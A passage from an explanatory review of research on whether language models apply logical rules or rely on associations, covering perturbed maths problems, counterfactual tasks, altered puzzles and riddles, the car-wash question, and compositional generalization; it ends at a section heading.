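None of this applies to the irrelevant clauses, which Długosz and colleagues left out. o1-preview's score fell from 96.0% to 77.4%, which is too large a drop to be chance, and lower-scoring models fell much further. The mistakes look associative. In school problems, a phrase such as "five of them were smaller" usually leads to a subtraction, and Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models also tended to multiply whenever a problem mentioned a discount.

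Some of the errors may instead come from misreading the question. Writers of school problems seldom include a number for no reason, so a reader may assume that Oliver threw the small kiwis away, and then do the arithmetic correctly. Without a comparison group of people, it is hard to know how much of the drop comes from such misreadings. They can't explain every error, though. One question asks what Liam should pay *now* for school supplies, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took off the 10% and got $261.90 instead of $291.

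The newest model in these experiments dates from September 2024, and Długosz and colleagues tested only older open models, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

### Removing the right answer from the options

Multiple-choice questions allow a similar test in any subject. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct option. They reasoned that a model could no longer succeed by picking the words that go best with the question. They used 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and 950 questions from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been public. The table gives results for 6 of the 16 models on MMLU in English, where random guessing scores 25%.

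| Model | Original options | Changed option | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

On average, the 16 models lost 57% of their accuracy. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, lost the smallest shares. Llama 2 7B comes third in the last column only because its accuracy was low to begin with.

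GPT-3.5's 9% is far below chance, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that it had learned from exam questions that "none of the others" is usually wrong, and that this association overrode the content of the questions.

The test does not separate recall from reasoning as cleanly as the researchers claim. Suppose a question asks for the capital of France and offers Lyon, Marseille, Nice and "None of the other answers". A model can answer correctly just by recalling "Paris" and noticing that it is missing. The changed question is also harder for anyone with partial knowledge. A student who half remembers the answer can often recognise it in a list, but to choose "none" the student has to be confident that the other three options are wrong. The researchers did not test people. They also did not tell the ordinary models to write out their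 working, which reasoning models do anyway, so part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from having room to check each option.

The evidence on contamination is mixed. Models lost a larger share of their accuracy on the public questions (57%) than on the private ones (50%), but the private exams are also at a lower level than much of MMLU. The 2025 paper treats differences between original and translated questions as another sign of contamination, even though the average losses were slightly larger in translation. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) summarizes the version published in IEEE Access and describes the differences between languages as minimal.

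### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Logic separates form from content more cleanly. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Even a valid syllogism, which draws a conclusion from two premises, can therefore have an absurd conclusion if a premise is false, and an invalid one can happen to have a true conclusion.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
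|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. So whales can walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

A system that judges only the form should do equally well in all four cells, but one that goes by whether the conclusion sounds right will accept the argument about roses and reject the one about whales. People often make both mistakes, and Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found similar content effects in language models.

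A content effect can arise in two ways. The model may have no procedure for judging validity and rely only on whether the conclusion is believable. Or it may have an unreliable procedure, so that its knowledge of whales affects its answer, much as the prior biased GPT-4 towards ordinary sentences when it decoded ciphers. Invented words help to distinguish these cases. If a model correctly rejects "All wugs need dax. Blickets need dax. So blickets are wugs" but accepts the argument about roses, it has something like the rule and its knowledge interferes. If it fails on both, there is no evidence that it has the rule.

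Recent reasoning models can err in the opposite direction. For *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 short arguments that follow ten patterns. Textbook logic and everyday judgement treat some of these patterns differently.

| | Valid in textbook logic | Not valid in textbook logic |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable in everyday life | It is raining. If it rains, the ground gets wet. So the ground is wet. | You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. |
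| Unacceptable in everyday life | 2 + 2 is not 5. So if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. | It is raining. So it is raining and cold. |

The inference about the blue car is valid because, in textbook logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. The inference about the cake is invalid because, in the same logic, "you may have cake or fruit" is true even if only fruit is allowed.

Ozeki and colleagues asked four reasoning models and three ordinary ones whether each conclusion followed. The reasoning models were nearly perfect where the two standards agree. On arguments like the one about the blue car, they gave the everyday answer almost 0% of the time. One of them used logical equivalences to correctly derive the odd conclusion of a similar argument about the Eiffel Tower. Ordinary models that wrote a chain of thought often came closer to everyday judgement, even when they shared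 a base model with the reasoning model. Telling the models to use common sense moved their answers only part of the way toward everyday judgement.

This result is evidence against the associative view, because the models followed the form of an argument to a conclusion that sounds ridiculous. Ozeki and colleagues present it as a weakness, and in a chatbot it may be one. The evidence against association isn't conclusive, because logic textbooks are full of examples like the blue car, and a model could have learned that this kind of sentence goes with "yes". The models were also less strict about permission, and fairly often accepted the cake argument, which textbook logic does not allow.

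### One rule at every length

A single score on a set of logic problems doesn't show whether a model has learned a rule but sometimes makes mistakes, or has only learned to handle certain kinds of problems. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) try to measure the underlying ability by testing one rule across a family of problems.

The main family of problems concerns a line of 4 to 1,024 people. The model receives statements in scrambled order ("Amy is in front of Bob") and must determine whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Each problem has a twin that rewords some statements in reverse ("Bob is behind Amy") without changing the facts. To count as competent, a model must answer both versions correctly at every length.

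No model met that condition. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.3% on lines of 4 people and 73.1% on lines of 1,024. At the longest length, it got both versions right in 56.8% of pairs and exactly one right in 32.7%. The second figure does not by itself show that wording affected the answers, because a model with the same accuracy that made errors at random, regardless of wording, would get exactly one version right in about 39% of pairs (2 × 0.731 × 0.269).

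Changing the words systematically gives better evidence of sensitivity to content. Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points, but turning all of them around lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2. Replacing "front" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 93.1% to 70.9%, and the model answered "yes" to 78% of questions although half of the right answers were "no". The same change raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.4% to 86.2%. The rule is the same in both vocabularies, so a model that used only the rule would not show either shift.

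All of these models answered with little or no written reasoning. Jiang and Zhai then varied how much GPT-5.4 could reason before answering. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people, original wording | 4 to 1,024 people, reworded | 2,048 people, original wording | 2,048 people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
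| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

This is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's pencil-and-paper check. In problems with up to 1,024 people, giving the model more room to reason removed nearly all the errors and nearly all the difference between wordings. This is consistent with the model having the rule but being unable to apply it reliably in one pass.

A large gap between wordings returned at 2,048 people. The researchers also changed how they presented the longest problems, so length may not be the only cause. The problems also require less inference than they seem to. A person at either end of the line appears in only one statement, so if Amy's only statement puts her in front of someone, she must be first. A model could therefore answer by finding one sentence among 2,047, and its errors may come from failing to find it.

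The condition itself is also so strict that occasional slips are enough to fail it, and people would fail it long before GPT-5.4 did.

### Do people fail in the same way?

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue that critics apply a double standard when they treat content effects as proof that a model isn't reasoning but don't conclude the same about people, who also show content effects. In Lupyan's earlier work, for example, people who could state the rule for even numbers often misjudged 798 as odd, and many who got it right still called it "less even" than 400.

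The new study gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of him. The correct answer is north. People averaged 71%. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched theirs, averaged 61% and tended to score lower on the same categories of problem as people did (r = 0.89).

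Irrelevant details sometimes greatly changed how people answered. When told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% answered correctly. The errors were more than lapses of attention, since people in another group tended to repeat their mistakes when shown the same questions again, and some participants wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

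To look for a cause, Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one token to another. They ran a model on a scenario, replaced one head's activity with its activity from a slightly different scenario, and measured how much the answer changed. Some heads mattered more when the scenarios differed in irrelevant content, such as "painting" changed to "mountain", and others when they differed in the relation that determines the answer, such as "north" changed to "south". Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the model's resemblance to people much more than switching off the relation-sensitive heads or heads chosen at random. The same held on average across 15 models.

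Their argument gives good support to the modest conclusion that if content effects are compatible with reasoning in people, finding them in a model does not rule out reasoning there. This removes an argument against reasoning in models but gives no reason to think that they apply rules, since a system could make human-like mistakes without having any rule.

Studdiford and Lupyan also draw a bolder conclusion, that people's everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern-matching. The size and consistency of the effects in people support this. The evidence from inside the models adds less support, because models learn from human writing and may copy the pattern of human errors whatever causes those errors in people. Content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off could remove input that later, more abstract steps need.

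Some of the human errors may again be errors of reading. A participant may assume the stove was mentioned for a reason and, since stew is heated on a stove, imagine the pot on it. For compass directions, Studdiford and Lupyan propose instead that a painting calls to mind an indoor scene, where people think in terms of left and right. People did do worse on compass questions about nearby objects (58%) than about distant ones (64%). But that explanation also suggests that "in front" and "behind" should be easier with nearby objects, and people did worse with nearby objects on those questions too (67% against 75%).

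The comparison is also weakest for the best models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average, and their answers were less like people's because they avoided many of the mistakes people make. The researchers did not examine how these two models work internally, so it is unclear whether they had better rules or better associations.

### Training on abstract logic

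If a logical rule works for any content, a model that learns one from bare symbols should be able to use it on ordinary sentences. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tested this with three kinds of puzzle:

- **Deduction:** find truth values for letters such as A and B that make a long logical formula true.
- **Induction:** work out the pattern in a sequence of numbers and give the next one.
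- **Abduction:** start from a conclusion and work backwards to the facts that could have produced it.

Two larger models wrote out solutions to about 16,000 such puzzles. The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on those solutions, one kind at a time or all three together. They used four training techniques, which produced 64 trained models. They tested each one on five sets of problems in ordinary language, including detective stories, fact-checking and FOLIO, a set of logic problems.

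The paper's headline gain of 14.60 points is the best result on a single task, which asks whether an explanation is plausible. Averages over all five tasks changed much less. The best trained Llama averaged 59.2%, up from 55.4% before training, and the best Qwen averaged 71.0%, up from 68.4%. Only 30 of the 64 trained models had a higher average than the model they started from. FOLIO scores improved for 41 of the 64, but 31 of the 32 Llama models got worse at detective stories.

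Cao and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that deduction transfers best. Training on deduction produced the best Qwen model, but training on abduction produced the best Llama model. Only 6 of the 16 models trained on deduction alone improved on average, fewer than for any other kind of training.

Some transfer from symbols to sentences occurred, but it was small and unreliable, and what transferred may not have been logic. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two models that wrote the training solutions, solved only 33% of the deduction test puzzles, and the researchers did not remove faulty solutions from the training data. Student models trained on its solutions still improved in several cases. They may have learned to write longer or more careful answers. A control group trained on equally long solutions to unrelated problems could have shown whether this was the case.

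An example that the researchers single out as a success shows how hard it is to judge what a model has learned. The premises place Barutin Cove on Snow Island, place Snow Island in the South Shetland Islands, and state, wrongly, that Antarctica is on the South Shetland Islands. The question is whether it follows that the cove is not in Antarctica. The original Qwen used its own knowledge of geography and answered "true". The version trained on deduction set out to reason from the premises as given and answered "false", which the researchers count as correct. But the premises put both the cove and Antarctica in the islands and don't establish whether the cove is in Antarctica, so the logical answer is "uncertain". The trained model reached "false" by treating the premise about Antarctica as if it placed the islands in Antarctica.

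## Familiar wording, different rule

Researchers also reverse the tests above, keeping a problem's familiar wording but changing its rule so that the usual answer is wrong. The associative and rule-based explanations then predict different answers, as well as different levels of accuracy.

Take 27 + 62, which is 89 in ordinary base 10. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten:

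1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 is nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The answer is 100.

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, because 27 becomes 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 becomes 56, and their sum is 81, which is 100 in base 9. Anyone who can carry in base 10 has to change only one number in the procedure, carrying at 9 instead of 10. A model that answers 89 has added in base 10, and 89 isn't a valid base-9 number because base 9 has no digit 9.

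### Eleven tasks with a changed rule

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 eleven tasks, each under its usual rule and under a changed one. These models are now obsolete.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 |
| Work out what a program does | Python, which numbers list items from 0 | An invented twin of Python that numbers them from 1 |
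| Write a program | Python | The same invented language |
| Find a sentence's main subject and verb | English word order | Another word order |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises that mostly fit common sense | Premises that contradict it |
| Locate objects from compass directions | Standard directions | Swapped or rotated directions |
| Draw an object with code | Upright | Upside down or on its side |
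| Place the fingers for a chord | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned |
| Name a note in a famous tune | The usual key | Another key |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Standard starting position | Knights and bishops swapped |
| Complete a trio in the card game SET | The number of shapes is the same on all three cards or different on all three | Two cards match and one differs |

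A model might fail because it has not understood the new rule. To check, the researchers also asked an easier question that depended on the same rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next (20 follows 18, for example). For the drawings, they asked for a line along the top of the picture as well as the object. GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

All four models generally did much worse under the changed rules, whether or not the prompt told them to think step by step. Some addition scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most tasks, the models still did better than random guessing. When asked for a rotated picture, GPT-4 sometimes put the line in the right place but drew the house or penguin upright.

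The models also did better when the changed rule was more common. They added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. Among the changes to compass directions, swapping north and south usually hurt performance the least, possibly because the vertical axis points down in some plotting software.

Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they acknowledge that a changed rule can make a task harder for anyone. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. A musician asked for a note in an unusual key may first recall the tune in its usual key and then shift it, which adds a step.

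Difficulty can't easily explain the differences among the bases, though. The models did better in base 8 than in base 9, even though sums in base 8 are longer on average. They also did better in base 16 than in base 11, even though base 16 needs six extra digit symbols and base 11 needs only one. Solved examples also helped less than they should have if the models only needed a reminder of the method. With up to 16 examples, GPT-4 narrowed the gap but still did substantially worse in bases 9, 11 and 16 than in base 10.

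The scores may also overstate the models' reasoning ability. Their training data probably included some of the changed rules, and some changes are easy to undo. If a logic problem about dogs is rewritten to be about headphones, a model can change it back and solve the familiar version.

A model whose performance drops sharply under a changed rule may still be using a rule. GPT-4 tended to do better under the changed rule on the problems where it also did better under the usual one, which suggests that it uses some of the same procedure for both. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum.

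A calculation with invented numbers shows why accuracy alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose a model uses the rule on 70% of problems and gets 90% of those right, and on the other 30% gives the answer that would be right in base 10. Its scores would be

usual rule: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 93%

changed rule: 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%

A system that always used the rule, but made more carrying mistakes in base 9, could have the same two scores. Its wrong answers would be numbers such as 90 or 110, whereas the mixed model would answer 89 or its equivalent in about four-fifths of its errors.

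### Letter strings and shuffled alphabets

The same kind of test led to a dispute about analogies. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that GPT-3, without training on those tasks, could solve many text-based analogy problems about as well as people. Some of the problems used strings of letters. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, then i j k l should change to i j k m.

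Two pairs of critics, Damian Hodel with Jevin West and Martha Lewis with Melanie Mitchell, suspected that the models relied on similar material in their training data. When they shuffled the alphabet, the models' scores fell. One shuffled alphabet contained the consecutive letters k w b f z t and, elsewhere, q a h v g m. Changing q a h v to q a h m moves the last letter two places along, so k w b f should change to k w b t. The rule is the same as in the ordinary alphabet, but knowing the usual order no longer helps.

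Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the original study had included problems designed from scratch, which were unlikely to be online. They blamed the new errors on counting, arguing that the shuffled problems require a solver to convert each letter into its position in the list, that language models are bad at counting list items, and that a model could therefore understand the analogy and still get the answer wrong.

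To test this, they compared GPT-4 with a version that could write and run code, and with 196 people. The version with code usually used it to look up the letters' positions, without being told to. It solved 40 of 60 problems that involved moving one place and 30 of 60 that involved moving two. People did about as well, and GPT-4 without code did much worse.

This comparison does not isolate counting, because the prompt told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code could write out its reasoning, and typically did. Writing out steps can help a lot by itself, as it did when GPT-4 decoded ciphers without running any code. A third condition with written steps but no code would have separated the effect of running code from the effect of writing out steps. Moving one place also doesn't obviously require counting, since the solver can read off the next letter.

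Some of the errors do fit the counting explanation. On ten problems, GPT-4 had to continue a sequence after an example that moved two places. It used code to measure the gap in the example only once, and that was the only problem it got right. In the other nine, it assumed that the gap was one place. But ten problems is a small sample, and failing to check the gap is arguably a mistake in reasoning as well as in counting.

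The reply is more convincing about association. GPT-4, when it could run code, did about as well on a second shuffled alphabet that the researchers had just made up, so it was not recalling published answers. Looking up a letter's position and moving along the list works for any alphabet, so it counts as applying a rule, even if the model needed a tool to do it reliably. Webb and colleagues also cite early evidence of structured operations inside the networks, but their own experiment tested only behaviour.

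### Changed rules in newer models

Reasoning models have clear procedures for arithmetic in unusual number bases. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes examples of models solving 66 + 50 in base 7 in two ways. One is to add column by column, where 6 + 5 is eleven, or one seven and four left over. The other is to convert the numbers to base 10, add 48 and 35 to get 83, and convert that back to base 7 to get 146. Both methods work in any base, so a model using either one is applying a rule, as long as the written steps produce the answer.

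Number bases may also have become a weaker test, because they are now a routine exercise. For example, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses base 7 alongside base 10 to test how eight open reasoning models benefit from repeated attempts. A model that has practised many such problems may do well on them without being able to adapt to an unfamiliar rule.

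Small models can still lose a lot of accuracy when the rules contradict what they have learned. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports such drops for two models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. On problems with contrary-to-fact rules, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion weights and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. The models' written reasoning often returned to memorised facts.

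Models seem to do better with more room to reason. *CTE-Bench* (2026) asked models to predict how software would behave after a change to its rules. Of the 37 steps where the change took effect in a small preliminary check, DeepSeek V4-Flash predicted 20 correctly with reasoning switched off and 29 with it switched on.

These tests differ too much from the original eleven tasks to show exactly how much of the 2023 gap remains. The clearest recent failures come from questions whose wording closely resembles a famous puzzle or an everyday decision.

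### Famous puzzles made easy

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make it trivial. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting takes one from each of two colours and adds two to the third. Adding two to a count changes its remainder after division by 3 in the same way as subtracting one, so every meeting lowers all three remainders by one, with 0 becoming 2. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always stay different. If every chameleon were the same colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder, which is impossible.

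The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. The models generally did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy versions, often reusing steps from the solution to the harder puzzle. The tests included reasoning models such as o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles, replacing the chameleons with football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. Every model did better on these than on the easy versions that resembled the originals, although the logic was the same. This makes it hard to blame the failures on a lack of reasoning ability and suggests that the familiar wording led the models to the wrong solution.

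Another possible explanation is that the models treated the change as a misprint. People who know the chameleon puzzle might assume that the second 15 should have been 13 and answer the question they thought the writer intended. The football version would avoid this problem too, because there is no famous original to correct it to.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a similar case. In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, a breeding pair multiplies month by month, but in this version the pair was "permanently infertile". An ordinary model correctly answered that the population would not grow. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, inferred that the infertility must be temporary, and calculated the usual growth.

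Guessing a writer's intention can be sensible, but here it required overriding an explicit word. A helpful reader who suspected a mistake could answer the question as written and mention the doubt. Some altered puzzles also have several defensible answers, so the researchers sometimes told the models to find the simplest valid one.

### Riddles that have lost their trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared models and people on 30 pairs of riddles. In one pair, the original riddle describes a cowboy who rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday follows Sunday.

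Nine models each answered all 60 questions ten times. A hundred people each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how many genuine riddles each model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | Not tested |
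| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. Mistakes in applying a rule would not produce that pattern. Multimodal models make a similar mistake when they report an optical illusion in a picture that only resembles a famous illusion.

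A model that remembers the original riddle can still answer the altered one correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the same share of the original riddles almost word for word, but Gemini got 86.0% of the altered ones right and Claude only 34.6%.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so the remaining people had no memorised solution to misapply. A better comparison would use people who knew the originals well. Some altered riddles also look like mistakes. A reader who sees "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?" might assume that the writer had garbled the riddle about a piano, when the intended answer is a locksmith.

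None of the models ran in thinking mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The models therefore had little room to reason, and the results don't show whether they could have noticed the change by working through the question.

### The car wash

In February 2026, a social media user asked four leading models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to get washed. The short distance is misleading because it is usually a good reason to walk. Unlike an altered riddle, this question has no famous original.

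Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the effect of distance in seven open models. They calculated

score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. Qwen3-32B averaged +5.9 at 100 metres, which makes "walk" about 365 times as probable as "drive". Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question, and the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all of them.

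The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and also asked the same question about going for coffee. Distance should matter for the coffee but not for the car wash, so a model that applied the requirement would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. The table shows the shortest tested distance at which each model favoured driving.

| Model | Car wash | Coffee shop |
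|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

The need for the car made all seven models more inclined to drive, but their preferences still changed with distance in much the same way as for coffee (r = 0.80 to 0.97). Even GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the right answer, followed this pattern. The need for the car seems to have shifted a familiar association between distance and driving without acting as a rule that overrides it. However, the researchers read the scores without letting the models write any reasoning first.

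A larger test allowed the models to reason as they normally would. Li and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios with a hidden requirement, and had 22 people help check which action was right. Each scenario had four versions:

- The hidden requirement applied.
- An added clause stated the requirement, as a hint.
- An added clause of similar length drew attention to the scenario without stating the requirement.
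- A small edit removed the requirement, so the other action became right.

Ten models answered each version seven times. They averaged 93.7% when the requirement was hidden, 98.5% with the hint, and 92.9% with the clause that did not state the requirement. The improvement therefore came from the hint's content, not just the extra words. Llama 4 Scout improved the most, from 80.4% to 96.7%, while the best models had almost no room to improve.

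An earlier benchmark by the same researchers had suggested a larger effect. On its 500 questions, 14 models averaged 59.2% without a hint and 74.5% with one. A question counted as correct only if the model got it right all ten times. But the hinted and unhinted questions also differed in other ways, so the smaller estimate is more reliable.

Car-wash problems, in which something has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. GPT-5.4 solved 47% of them and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved them all. The original question had spread widely online by then, so some models may have learned the answer to this kind of problem.

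The version without the requirement is especially useful because a model that has merely learned to say "drive" when a question mentions a car wash will also say it when the car isn't needed. Average accuracy on this version was only 78.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 100% to 81.6%. Some apparent successes therefore came from choosing the more cautious or laborious action whether or not the situation required it. The people who checked the scenarios made this mistake in about 10% of their ratings, but the researchers used those ratings to choose the scenarios, so the comparison favours people.

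Telling four of the models to think step by step barely changed how well they distinguished the two situations. Asking for a list of necessary conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse at this, because it more often applied requirements that were absent.

Models often fail to use knowledge they have. *BrainBench* (2026) offers this explanation for an average accuracy of 40% on similar brainteasers. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested the explanation by asking about the missing fact without the misleading task, and the models usually supplied it. In the main test, the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided only 54.8% of 1,145 traps, such as a plan to use a lighter 50 metres underwater. The researchers kept the questions that had already fooled a strong reasoning model, so the result does not show how often models make these errors in everyday use.

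## Combining known steps into longer solutions

Most of the problems discussed so far take only a few steps. Longer problems test whether a model can combine steps it has learned into a sequence that is new to it.

### Recombining simple commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether networks can combine known steps, using a small artificial language called SCAN. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" means jumping three times, and "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, repeated four times. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

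The results depended on how the researchers divided the commands between training and testing. When they chose 80% at random for training, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy. But when they trained networks on commands that take up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that take 24 to 48, the best network scored only 20.8%. Giving it the correct number of actions raised its score to 60.2%, so part of the difficulty was determining when to end the sequence. The networks also failed badly when "jump" had appeared in training only by itself, even though other verbs had appeared in every kind of command.

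Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do better on some of these tests. Millière and Buckner report nearly perfect accuracy when a test puts known words into familiar sentence structures, and some transformers develop circuits that track variables. Transformers still have trouble with length, as did the network that Lake and Baroni trained on many small languages in 2023, which failed on extra repetitions.

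### Matching parts of a calculation

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, proposed an explanation for why language models do well on short problems and badly on long ones. They drew each problem as a computation graph, which has a node for every intermediate result and arrows from the results that go into it. For 7 × 49, the graph contains these steps:

1. 7 × 9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6.
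2. 7 × 4 = 28, and 28 + 6 = 34.
3. Join 34 and 3 to get 343.

Parts of this graph also occur in other problems, such as 7 × 29, which begins with the same first step. Dziri and colleagues suggest that models learn such fragments from their training data and string them together, without learning the general procedure that produces them. They call this "linearized subgraph matching". If they are right, models should succeed when the training data contains the fragments a problem needs, and fail when a problem needs unfamiliar ones.

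GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger numbers. Researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It then solved almost all new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every written step. Training it for much longer, at a cost of $50,000, did not help.

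The models also learned shortcuts that gave them parts of an answer. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 7 × 49 ends in 3 because 7 × 9 does. A partly correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model did the whole calculation.

A model that relied on association would be expected to fail just beyond the sizes it was trained on, as these models did. The link between success and familiar fragments is weaker evidence, because practicing the parts of a calculation would also help someone learning the rule. The models tested, GPT-3 and GPT-4, are also long obsolete.

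### How errors add up

Dziri and colleagues also blamed the accumulation of small errors over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake, then

P(no error in n steps) = pⁿ

Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for n gives the longest problem that the model can solve at that rate:

n = ln s / ln p

With 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake. With 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing 693. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore let a model solve much longer problems.

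*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant. The researchers gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Since the researchers supplied both the plan and the knowledge, any errors came from carrying out the steps.

Without a chain of thought, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free total, and the models' error rate rose as they went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more mistakes the conversation contained, the more likely the model was to get the next addition wrong, even though the task was still only to add a number to the last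 total. This looks like association, with the model continuing an error-filled conversation by making more errors.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Reasoning models could also complete many more steps in a single answer. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. But the task is easier than most long problems because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, whereas a proof has steps that depend on earlier ones.

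### Apple's puzzles

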